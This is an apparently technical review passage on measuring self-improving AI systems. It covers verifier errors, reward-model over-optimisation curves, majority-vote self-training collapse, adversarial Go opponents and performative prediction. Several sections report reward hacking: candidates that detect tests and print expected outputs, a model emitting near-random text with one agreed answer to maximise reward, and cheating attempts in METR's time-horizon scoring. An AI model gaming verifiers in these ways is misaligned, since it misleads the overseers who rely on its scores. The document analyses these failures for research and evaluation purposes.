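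The new system's score rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark, so it retained 92% of its gain. The original DGM retained only 69% but finished higher on the full benchmark, at 30.7%. The new system retained more partly because its starting agent did unusually badly on the full benchmark. If that agent had scored 14.2%, as the DGM's did, the same final score would give a retained gain of 63%.

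A robotics test changed the task much more. During the loop, agents wrote reward functions, which define the goal for a learning algorithm, so that a simulated four-legged robot would learn to walk forward. In the final test, agents had to write a reward function that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. A good reward function for walking does not train a robot to jump, so an agent could not just reuse its old answer. The median score on the new task rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 of a standard function that rewards height directly.

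Part of that improvement came from knowing the simulator. The starting agent often wrote code that did not run, for instance because it used nonexistent variables. The improved agents had built up notes on which variables were valid. Those notes are useful for both walking and jumping, but they would be much less useful in a different simulator, which the experiment did not include.

In a third test, agents had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and the score on unseen papers rose from 0.0 to 0.710. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that the starting agent's answers were in a format that the scorer could not read. Its score is therefore a misleading baseline, and a fairer one would be the same model with a few lines of code to extract its answer. The self-improved agent's lead over a working system was much smaller, at 0.08, because the reviewer that people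 built for the AI Scientist-v2 project scored 0.630.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the ability to improve agents transfers. They took improvers that had developed on paper review and robotics, stopped them from changing further, and gave them 50 rounds to produce an agent that could grade Olympiad mathematics. The original improver made no gain in the median run, while the transferred improvers made a large gain. A control experiment indicated that nearly all of this gain came from the improver rather than from the task-solving code that came with it. But the starting grader scored zero because of its output format, and the transferred improvers may have done well partly because they had already learned to fix that problem.

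The Mendel Gödel Machine has the highest score. Earlier systems typically show an agent one failed attempt and prompt it to change its code. Liu and colleagues add comparisons with the same agent's attempts at other tasks and with another agent's attempt at the same task. If an agent fails two unrelated tasks in the same way, the cause is more likely to be a general fault than something specific to one task. Changes that fix general faults should, in principle, transfer better.

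With the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the system raised its Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% by improving its scaffold. The improved scaffold scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This shows that it works with another model, but not how much it helped, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro may have scored well with the original scaffold too. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro had started at 90%, the improved scaffold would have added 6.9 points, which is a retained gain of only 16% but would have removed 69% of the remaining failures.

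### Losing ground without any change of task

A loop sometimes does worse on new cases, even from the same source as the old ones. Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) found this at Massachusetts General Hospital in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*. Their loop, Pythia, writes instructions for a language model that reads clinical notes and decides whether a patient has a given symptom.

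Each run began with only the name of the symptom. The model classified 200 development notes, and other agents (the same model with different instructions) explained its errors and rewrote the prompt. They added more things to look for if the model missed too many real cases, and exclusions if it raised too many false alarms. After seven rounds, Cagan and colleagues compared the prompts on 200 other notes from the same dataset. Their main measure was F1, which combines the share of real cases found (sensitivity) with the share of flagged notes that are real cases.

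| Symptom | Share of notes | F1, round 1 | F1, round 7 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | −45% |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | −17% |
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | −64% |

For brain fog, a symptom of Long COVID, sensitivity swung between 0% and 100% from round to round. An attempt to reduce false alarms made the model miss cases, and an attempt to recover those cases produced more false alarms. In rounds 3 and 6 the model found no cases, but its accuracy was still 95 to 97% because almost every note was negative. The swings occurred even though Pythia returned to the previous prompt whenever F1 on the development notes fell, and treated the failed prompt as an example to avoid.

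Cagan and colleagues call this *optimisation instability* and conclude that it is worse for rarer symptoms. Their figures do not fit that pattern, since shortness of breath was the most common symptom and lost far more than chest pain. The brain fog results also rest on only six patients (3 per cent of 200 notes), so each patient moves the sensitivity by 17 percentage points. The swing from none to all did occur in those six notes, but the F1 scores of 0.25 and 0.09 are rough estimates.

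They then tried two remedies. One was a guiding agent that monitored the scores and redirected the loop when they stopped improving. With this agent, the F1 for brain fog was 0.47 on the development notes and zero on the others. The group's web summary, CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), states that the guiding agent made the swings worse, whereas the paper reports smaller swings on the development notes and more overfitting.

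The other remedy let all seven rounds finish and then picked the prompt with the best development score. This prevented catastrophic failure, as Cagan and colleagues report, but for all three symptoms the chosen prompt was the one from round 1. Stopping after that round would have given the same results. The experiment therefore shows that returning to an earlier prompt can limit the damage, but it provides no evidence that the later rounds were worth running.

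Choosing the prompt from round 2 would have raised the brain fog score from 0.25 to 0.44. But the development notes also contained only a handful of cases, so they couldn't be used to identify that prompt reliably. A team working on a rare condition should collect more positive cases before refining its selection rule.

### Strong Go programs and unusual opponents

In self-play, a program improves by playing against versions of itself, so the loop produces its own tasks. On average, Go programs trained this way play far better than people. In 2022, however, Wang and colleagues showed that opponents trained specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest of these programs, could do so reliably. The rules and scoring had not changed. KataGo's rating had not revealed this weakness, because a rating summarises results against the opponents a program has already played.

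*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three ways to remove the weakness. The first trained the program on positions of the kind that had beaten it. The second alternated between training new opponents and training the program against them. The third replaced the program's convolutional neural network with a vision transformer, to see whether the convolutional design caused the weakness. Some defended programs withstood the earlier opponents, but newly trained opponents beat all of them. In one case, retraining the old opponent took just 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and the opponent won with a slight variation on its original strategy.

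Go should be a favourable case for robustness. The programs are much stronger than human players, and because the game is zero-sum, playing well against unusual opponents need not conflict with playing well in general. Many other tasks have neither advantage. The failure of all three defences therefore suggests that similar weaknesses elsewhere will be hard to remove.

The defended programs also show why a team should not keep reusing a changed task after repairing the system to pass it. The first opponent was a good test until the defences were added. After that, beating it showed only that the program could handle that opponent, and the team needed a new opponent to find out whether the weakness was gone.

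These opponents are a much harsher test than an ordinary change of task, because they were trained to find ways to make the program lose. The Go results matter most where someone benefits from a system's failure, as in fraud detection or security. They are weaker evidence of how often a system will fail in normal use, such as spreadsheet work, where the user isn't trying to make it fail.

### Is some loss normal?

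Most trained systems perform worse when their tasks change. A defender of self-improvement can therefore argue that a drop in the improved system's performance is to be expected, and that the fair test is to compare it with the starting system on the same changed tasks.

This argument has force because a change in how common a symptom is can lower F1 sharply even if the system is just as good at judging each note. HealthDay's *AI model can screen for cognitive impairment from clinical notes* (2026) describes an earlier study from Massachusetts General Hospital with such a change, in which researchers tuned their system on a balanced set of notes and then tested it on notes with a realistic share of cases.

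Suppose a starting system classifies 70% of positive notes and 70% of negative notes correctly, and a loop raises both figures to 90%. When half the notes are positive, F1 rises from 0.70 to 0.90. When only 3% are positive, false alarms greatly outnumber real cases, and F1 rises from 0.12 to 0.35. The improved system's F1 is 0.55 lower in the second case, but the gain from the loop is 0.23 instead of 0.20, a retained gain of 114%. The drop in F1 comes from the rarity of positive notes, so it is not a fair measure of the loop.

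Comparing the improved system with the starting system also helps when a language model has already seen the benchmark. Zhang, Hu and colleagues note that SWE-bench tasks are likely to be in models' training data, while Polyglot tasks are less likely to be. Scores may therefore fall on unfamiliar tasks for reasons unrelated to the loop. If the loop changes only the scaffold, the starting system uses the same model and has the same advantage on familiar tasks. If the loop trains the weights, it may have caused the memorisation, in which case the loop is responsible for the lost gain.

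But the starting system is a poor baseline when it barely works, as with the paper-review agent. It is also the wrong baseline for judging whether self-improvement is more fragile than other ways of improving a system, because it was never tuned to the original tasks and so has no gains from tuning to lose when the tasks change. To judge that, a team would have to compare the self-improved system with one that engineers had tuned by hand on the same original tasks, and test both on the changed ones.

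A high retained gain also doesn't make a system the best choice. On shortness of breath, Cagan and colleagues found that a simple list of expert-chosen terms scored 0.79, while the prompt that Pythia selected scored 0.75. A hospital choosing between them would have little reason to consider how much the prompt had improved since its first draft.

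## Testing the improved system under a different verifier

A system's gain can carry over to new tasks and still come from the verifier's mistakes, because the same verifier often scores both the original tasks and the new ones. A judge model that overrates long answers will overrate them on unfamiliar questions too. A team has to score the same system with a different verifier to find out how much of the gain depends on the original verifier.

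### How selection finds the verifier's errors

A verifier's score for a candidate is the candidate's true quality plus an error. Even if the errors average zero over all candidates, they average above zero over the winners, because an overrated candidate is more likely to come first.

Suppose a verifier's score is the sum of true quality and error, which are independent and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates then scores 3.5 on average, and half of that is error. With a more accurate verifier, whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, only a fifth of the top score would be error.

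Rare but large errors do more damage. Suppose instead that the verifier scores ordinary candidates without error, but one candidate in 1,000 exploits a bug that gives it the top score, for instance by detecting the tests and printing the expected output. Assume such a candidate has average quality, 0.

| Candidates | Bell-curve errors: winner's score | Bell-curve errors: winner's true quality | Rare exploit: winner's true quality |
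|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

A wider search always helps when the verifier's errors follow a bell curve, though the system improves less than its score does. If the verifier has a rare exploitable bug, widening the search helps only until it becomes likely to find that bug. A self-improvement loop searches widely even if each round is small, since ten candidates a round add up to 1,000 after a hundred rounds. Once the loop adopts an exploit, later versions can inherit it.

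### Over-optimisation curves

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in reward models. Because human ratings were too expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

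They used two methods of optimisation. In *best-of-n* sampling, the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one, while reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. For both, they measured how far the output had moved from the initial model's by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which compares two probability distributions. For best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 when *n* is 1,000. With *d* = √KL, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score. Setting their derivatives to zero locates the peaks:

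| | Best-of-*n* | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score, *R*(*d*) | *d*(α − β*d*) | *d*(α − β log *d*) |
| Distance *d* at the peak | α/(2β) | *e*^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β*e*^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain back to zero at | 2 times the peak distance | 2.7 times the peak distance |

Here α sets the early rise and β the later decline. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25 in best-of-*n*, the gain peaks at one standard deviation of the gold score when *d* = 2, or about 150 candidates. With 60,000 candidates, it falls to 0.66 standard deviations.

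Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it on up to 60,000. The formula successfully predicted results that weren't used to choose it. Bell-curve errors in the proxy can't explain the decline in true quality, because true quality would then keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

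Larger proxies had a smaller β, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the initial model stopped the optimisation earlier but did not measurably raise the gold score at a given distance from that model.

These curves come from fairly weak models from 2022, which could not deliberately manipulate the proxy. The gold model stands in for people, so the experiment does not measure any gap between its ratings and what people want. The reinforcement-learning formula fails near *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite.

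Later work found the same pattern in other settings but gave less support to the exact equations. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, also over-optimise. With GPT-4's preferences as the outside measure, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results, but a quadratic in *d* fitted about as well. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combined several reward models, which can help where they make different mistakes but does little about a bias they all share.

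Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a model in which true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a reward model learns from *M* comparisons and the optimiser may move a distance of at most *K*, measured as KL, the expected gain is at most

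σ√(2 min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*))),

where *p* is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit, and more data raises it very slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases √log *M* by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule over that range with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 99.0% for log *M* and 57% for *M* itself. The results clearly show diminishing returns, but those for the smallest proxy barely distinguish between the two logarithmic formulas. The team selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they did not test the rule on a model whose weights change during training. They also did not test it with human raters.

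### How kinds of verifier fail

A learned judge is only one kind of verifier, and other kinds make other mistakes:

| Verifier | Typical wrong acceptance | Typical wrong rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A valid proof of a statement that misses what the builders meant | A sound argument that nobody has written in the formal language |
| Executed tests | A program that fails on inputs the tests leave out | A correct program that formats its output differently |
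| Learned judge | A long, fluent answer that contains an error | A correct answer in a style the judge dislikes |
| The model's own agreement or confidence | A mistake that the model makes consistently | A correct answer that the model rarely gives |

Chen and colleagues rank these verifiers from most to least reliable, in the order shown in the table, and call the ranking the *verification hierarchy*. Proof checkers are sound by construction but cover few tasks, while a model's confidence is available for almost any task but is the easiest to exploit. In the papers they surveyed, loops with higher-ranked verifiers showed stronger self-improvement. They call this "a qualitative pattern" and "not a measured law".

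The ranking describes kinds of verifier, so a particular test suite can still be worse than a particular judge. The pattern could also have other causes, since language models have been trained heavily on tasks with good verifiers, such as programming.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, counted where people have built such loops. They grouped fields into five levels by how results are verified: (1) executable tests and exact answers, (2) simulation, (3) reproduction of a published result, (4) laboratory protocols, and (5) expert grading without a known answer. Of 55 loops in 22 fields, 53 were in fields on the first three levels. Fields whose results are easier to verify had more loops, even after they controlled for how well models already performed in each field. The count shows where researchers find loops practical to build but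 doesn't measure how much those loops improve.

### Training on the model's own agreement

The bottom of the hierarchy has had the most direct tests. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematical language model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without using any correct answers. In each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. The most common final answer to each problem served as its label, and every solution with that answer earned a reward.

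This worked well at first. On two of three training sets, the model's peak accuracy on separate competition problems matched that of a model trained with correct answers. On the third and harder set, DAPO, with about 17,400 problems, accuracy rose at a similar rate for the first 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed at about the same time as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earns the maximum reward because all the solutions agree.

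Repeated rounds of self-improvement can make a model's answers more consistent but less accurate. Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer to a question 50% of the time, the correct answer 40% and other answers 10%, and each round multiplies the odds of the most common answer by *e*. After five rounds, it gives the wrong answer 99% of the time and the correct one about 0.5%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that, for a single question, the probability of the most likely answer goes to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

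Later experiments found the same separation in other models:

- *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems. Agreement rose much faster than in training with correct answers, without a matching gain in accuracy.
- *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a smaller model on problems where its majority answer was nearly always wrong. Agreement approached 100% and accuracy fell to zero.
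- *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that long training on majority votes eventually failed for every model tested except one specialised in mathematics. Rewarding that model for its own confidence still led to collapse after about 200 steps.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found across benchmarks that the majority answer is wrong more often on harder problems. Wrong majorities can cause collapse, but it can also happen in other ways. In an example from *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model reasoned correctly but gave "0" as its final answer, apparently because answering "0" had become the most reliable way to make its answers agree with each other.

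None of this explains why the method works at the start. If training on one question didn't affect the model's answers to others, it could at best make the model always give its initial majority answer to each question. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that training on one question does affect the others, because they all share the model's weights. In a batch of practical size, a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

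The effect of the errors therefore depends on how they add up across many questions. If they push the weights in unrelated directions, their sum grows with the square root of the number of questions, while the useful signal grows in proportion to that number, so quadrupling the batch halves the relative size of the errors. If they push in the same direction, a larger batch does not reduce their relative size.

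Wilson and colleagues compared the direction of the majority-vote update with that of the update from correct answers. They used the cosine between the two, which is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when one update points away from the other. On five models, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error. They then added errors to the correct labels. Reversing 20% of the labels at random left the direction intact, but reversing 20% by a rule based on answer length cut the cosine to 0.29. Reversing about 31% by the same rule made it negative.

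A verifier's error rate alone is therefore a weak predictor of how much harm it will do. If a judge is wrong 20% of the time, random errors mostly slow the loop down, but errors that favour long answers can send it in the wrong direction. The experiment also produced a result that conflicts with the hierarchy, in which learned judges rank above majority voting. On one small model, majority voting pointed closer to the correct direction (0.997) than a learned reward model did (0.982).

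The training runs in this study lasted only about 20 steps, so they do not conflict with a collapse after several hundred. On 500 test problems, training with correct labels raised the accuracy of the model's majority answer from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training with majority votes raised it only to 77.2%. The errors from successive steps were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

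Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to avoid the collapse. Labels for 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, were enough to determine when to stop training. Training only on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse beyond the end of the experiment. Using fixed labels from the original model's majority votes also delayed it beyond that point, and final accuracy was about the same as with labels that changed during training.

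Wilson and colleagues reached a different conclusion about fixed labels. In their measurements, labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but delivered far less of the correct update. The two groups used different models, and Wilson's group measured the quality of single updates while the other measured accuracy after long training. A model may learn less per step from fixed labels, but the labels may stay useful for longer because the model cannot change them by agreeing with itself. Nobody has tested that explanation directly.

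### Cases where the scoring rule changed the result

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR considered none of these figures robust.

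The way a team counts cheating can turn a gain into a loss. Suppose the old version of an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly and never cheats, while the new version solves 48 honestly and passes 12 others by cheating. Counting the cheats as successes gives a gain of 10 points, and counting them as failures gives a loss of 2. Excluding them gives 48 out of 88, or 54.5%, a gain of 4.5 points. A team should report all three figures and keep the transcripts so others can apply a different rule.

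SWE-bench Verified had the opposite problem, since some of its tests rejected correct solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138 had such tests. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark. The rate among the other 362 is probably lower, since faulty tests are one reason models fail.

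OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that reproduces the published fix from its training data could pass a faulty test that rejects an equally good solution written from scratch. Some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain on this benchmark could in principle come from meeting the tests' unstated requirements, though its gains on Polyglot show that this cannot be the whole explanation.

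### Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers

The cheating attempts and the faulty tests call for different repairs, so a team should measure wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. If a system is truly correct on a share *q* of tasks, and the verifier accepts a share *a* of its wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of its correct ones, then

measured pass rate = *q*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *q*)*a*.

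If the system solves *q* = 40% of tasks, and the verifier accepts *a* = 5% of wrong answers and rejects *b* = 10% of correct ones, the measured success rate is 39%. This is close to the true rate because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If the system then learns to write wrong answers that the verifier accepts more often, and *a* rises to 25%, the measured rate rises to 51% although the system solves no more tasks. If it instead learns the format that the verifier requires, and *b* falls to zero, the measured rate rises to 43%. That gain is real if users need the same format, but otherwise it comes only from the scoring.

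In a self-improvement loop, wrong acceptances usually do more harm than wrong rejections. Suppose 5% of proposed updates are real improvements, and the verifier accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Only 32% of accepted updates are then real improvements. Halving the wrong rejections raises that share to 33%, while halving the wrong acceptances raises it to 49%. Wrong rejections matter more when good proposals are so rare that each one must be kept.

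To estimate both rates, experts can check a random sample of accepted answers and another of rejected answers without knowing which is which. The samples give the share of mistakes in each group, and weighting the groups by size gives *a* and *b*. The team has to repeat this for later generations, because selection changes the answers the verifier receives. A verifier that judged 95% of the first generation's answers correctly may be much less accurate on the fifth's.

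### The rescoring table

Builders often repair or retrain the verifier while the loop is running. The log then mixes changes in the system with changes in how the verifier scores it. A rescoring table separates the two:

1. Save every generation of the system, with its memory and its answers to a fixed set of tasks.
2. Save every version of the verifier, including its prompt, its settings and the model behind it.
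3. Score the saved answers of every generation with every version of the verifier.
4. Score the same answers with an outside evaluation, such as expert grading.

Using saved answers ensures that differences along a row come only from the scoring. If the verifier is a language model, it should score each answer several times, since its ratings also vary.

The numbers in this example are invented. The loop used verifier V1 to choose generation 1, V2 to choose generation 2 and V3 to choose generation 3. Bold marks the scores that would appear in the loop's log.

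| Generation | V1 | V2 | V3 | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting system) | 50 | 42 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | **62** | 48 | 45 | 46 |
| 2 | 64 | **60** | 50 | 49 |
| 3 | 65 | 61 | **61** | 48 |

Each column shows how the system changed, as measured by a single verifier. Every generation scores higher than the one before with all three verifiers, so the system was still changing even though the logged scores of 62, 60 and 61 look like a plateau. Differences within a row come from the verifier, since the system is the same. Generation 1 scores 62 with V1 and 48 with V2, so V2 is much stricter about that system.

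The drop in the logged score from 62 to 60 therefore combines a loss of 14 points from the stricter verifier with a gain of 12 from the new system. If the system changes first, the new system adds 2 points and the stricter verifier then removes 4. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because generation 2 improved mostly in ways that only V2 rewards.

In every round, the system improved most on the verifier used to select the update. Generation 1 gained 12 points on V1 but only 5 or 6 elsewhere. Generation 3 gained 11 points on V3 and 1 on each older verifier, but lost 1 on the outside evaluation. An update that scores well only on the verifier used to select it has probably exploited that verifier. It could also have fixed a fault that only the new verifier detects, but then the outside score should rise too. The team should keep generation 2, or gather more outside scores if a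 one-point difference is within the noise.

The comparison reveals more of the exaggeration in a score when the verifiers make different errors. In the bell-curve example, the best of 100 candidates scored 3.5 on the verifier used to select it. A second verifier with unrelated errors would score it 1.8 on average, which is its true quality. If the two verifiers' errors had a correlation of 0.8, the second score would average 3.2, and most of the exaggeration would remain. Two judges built on the same language model may well have errors that similar, so at least one column should come from a different kind of verifier.

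Rescoring also doesn't show where the loop would have gone under another verifier. A team can test this by running the loop twice from the same saved generation, once with the old verifier and once with the new one, and comparing the end points. This directly measures what the sensitivity formula predicts for smooth update maps.

### A fixed verifier or a changing one

Using the same verifier throughout makes every generation comparable, but the verifier becomes less reliable as the loop finds its errors. Changing it can fix those errors and cover new behaviour, but scores from different generations are then no longer on the same scale.

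Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of replacing the reward model during training. If training covers a distance *d* in *k* equal stages, each starting with a newly trained reward model, the final gold score rises by β*d* log *k* compared with a single stage. Going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up, and it must fail once the stages become too short.

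*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining in a similar simulation. Over-optimisation shrank with each iteration as the reward models came closer to the gold model, but the improvements began to level off after three iterations. Restarting each iteration from the original language model was the most reliable approach, though it left less room for optimisation.

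A changing verifier helps when each change brings in information from outside the loop. A retrained reward model does this by learning from new ratings. In majority-vote training, the labels also change at every step, but they come only from the model's own outputs, so the loop can still collapse.

In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) recommend treating the evaluator as part of the system and tracking changes to it. They distinguish *evaluator drift*, in which the criteria change, from the distorted selection that a fixed but biased evaluator can cause. In the rescoring table, drift appears as scores that change along a row. A constant bias leaves the rows flat, so it shows only when scores from the outside evaluation rise more slowly than those in the verifier's own column.

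A practical compromise is to change the verifier only between blocks of rounds. At each change, the team scores several saved generations with both the old and new verifiers and starts a new line on the chart, rather than joining scores from different scales.

The outside evaluation also becomes biased if the team uses it to pick a generation. Suppose ten saved generations are equally good and their outside scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will then be about 3 points too high on average, so the team needs fresh tasks and new ratings to measure the system it picked.

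## Testing updates that change the world they are deployed in

An evaluation of an update can be accurate when a team runs it but wrong after deployment, because the update changes how other people and systems behave. For example, a self-driving car's planner, the program that chooses its path, may score well in a simulation where other cars repeat recorded movements, then do worse when other cars react to it.

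### Recorded and reacting traffic

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes nuPlan, a driving benchmark that tests planners in both recorded and reacting traffic. In recorded traffic, the other road users follow a log of real movements, whatever the tested car does. In reacting traffic, the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that adjusts a car's speed according to the car in front, but pedestrians and cyclists still follow the log.

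*Plan-R1* (2025) lists scores out of 100 for many planners, including PlanTF and PLUTO, both from 2024:

| Scenarios | PlanTF, recorded | PLUTO, recorded | PlanTF, reacting | PLUTO, reacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test14-random | 85.6 | 89.9 | 79.6 | 78.6 |
| Test14-hard | 69.7 | 70.0 | 61.6 | 59.7 |
| Val14 | 84.3 | 88.9 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

PLUTO scores higher than PlanTF on all three sets of scenarios in recorded traffic, so a team that tested only there would switch to PLUTO. In traffic that reacts, PLUTO scores lower on two of the sets, by 1.0 and 1.9 points. These losses are small and come without margins of error, so they may be partly noise. But the 4.3-point lead that PLUTO had on Test14-random in recorded traffic disappears when the traffic reacts.

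Recorded traffic can make a planner look worse or better than it is. *SimNet* (2021) found that when a planner drove slightly slower than the car in the log, the car behind sometimes ran into it, which a real driver would have avoided. The same test also hid the fact that the planner had learned to wait at an intersection until the car behind it began to move. The recorded car always moves, but a car that reacts to the planner waits for it to go first, so both stay stopped.

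Recorded traffic is still useful for training. *DriveMLP* (2026) uses it deliberately, because the human driver's recorded path is a reliable guide only while other road users move as they did in the log. In an experiment in *Plan-R1*, training in recorded traffic raised a planner's score in reactive traffic from 82.8 to 87.4. Training in simulated reactive traffic instead raised it to 90.0, so recorded traffic gave nearly two thirds of that improvement.

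### When a model changes its own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of models that influence the data they later learn from. In its example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues call such predictions *performative*.

Let θ be the model's parameters and *D*(θ) the distribution of data that appears once the builders deploy that model. If ℓ(*z*; θ) is the loss on an example *z*, the model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it produces:

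PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over *z* from *D*(θ).

The *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. In repeated retraining, each round fits a new model to the data that the previous model produced, as if those data would stay the same. A fixed point of this process is *performatively stable*, meaning that no other model would do better on the data that this model produces. A stable model is not necessarily optimal, because another model might do better on the data that it would produce itself.

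Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. Suppose a model forecasts an event with probability 0.5 + θ, and its actual probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ, so a higher forecast makes the event more likely. The stable model, with θ = 0.25, forecasts 75%, and the event happens 75% of the time. The optimal model, with θ = 1/3, forecasts 83%, and the event happens only 77% of the time, but its average squared error is 0.183 instead of 0.188. The optimal model is overconfident because higher forecasts make the outcome easier to predict. Retraining would lower its forecast towards 75%.

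### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The three symbols have these meanings:

- ε, the *sensitivity*, limits how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that examples must move to turn one distribution into the other.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters change. A large γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model for a given set of data.
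- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.

Under this condition, retraining is a contraction with factor εβ/γ. With γ = 1, β = 2 and ε = 0.4, the threshold for ε is 0.5 and the factor is 0.4 × 2/1 = 0.8. Each round therefore reduces the distance to the stable model to at most 80% of its previous value, and ten rounds reduce it to at most 11% of the starting distance.

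*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the stable model is the worst one available. With the same three numbers and a single parameter θ between −1 and 1, the loss is −2θ*z* + ½θ², and deploying θ produces the data *z* = 0.4θ. The best new model on those data is 0.8θ, so retraining moves θ steadily towards 0. But the performative risk is −0.3θ², which is highest at 0.

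| Update | Old model's loss | New model's loss on the old data | New model's loss once deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 0.8 | −0.300 | −0.320 | −0.192 |
| 0.8 → 0.64 | −0.192 | −0.205 | −0.123 |
| 0.64 → 0.512 | −0.123 | −0.131 | −0.079 |

Each update lowers the loss on the existing data, so it looks like an improvement, but the loss rises once the data change in response to the update. A team that tracked only the distance between successive models would see smooth convergence.

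The outcome in this example depends on how strongly the data respond to the model (ε). If ε is below γ/(2β), which is 0.25 here, the stable model at 0 is the best one. If ε is between 0.25 and 0.5, retraining still converges to 0, but 0 is the worst choice. Perdomo and colleagues prove a limit on the distance between stable and optimal models, but the limit in this example is 1.6, and every permitted model is already within 1 of 0.

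Builders may accept a stable model. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), they usually want the optimal model, but a stable one is easier to find and certify.

### When the response is too strong

At or above the threshold, retraining may never settle. Suppose a school supports every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below one half, and students graduate only if they get support. If the model predicts that everyone will fail, the school supports everyone, and everyone graduates. The retrained model then predicts that everyone will graduate, so nobody gets support and nobody graduates. The predictions alternate forever with each retraining.

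Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite Wisconsin's public schools, where graduation rates jump at such a cut-off, though the jump is much smaller. They show that builders can still get stability by keeping the models from many rounds and picking one at random for each prediction. This mixture is stable however the predictions change the data, provided the training method has *no regret*, meaning that over many rounds its average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. In the school example, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest round also brings the predictions close to one half, the optimal value there, but a stable mixture is not always optimal.

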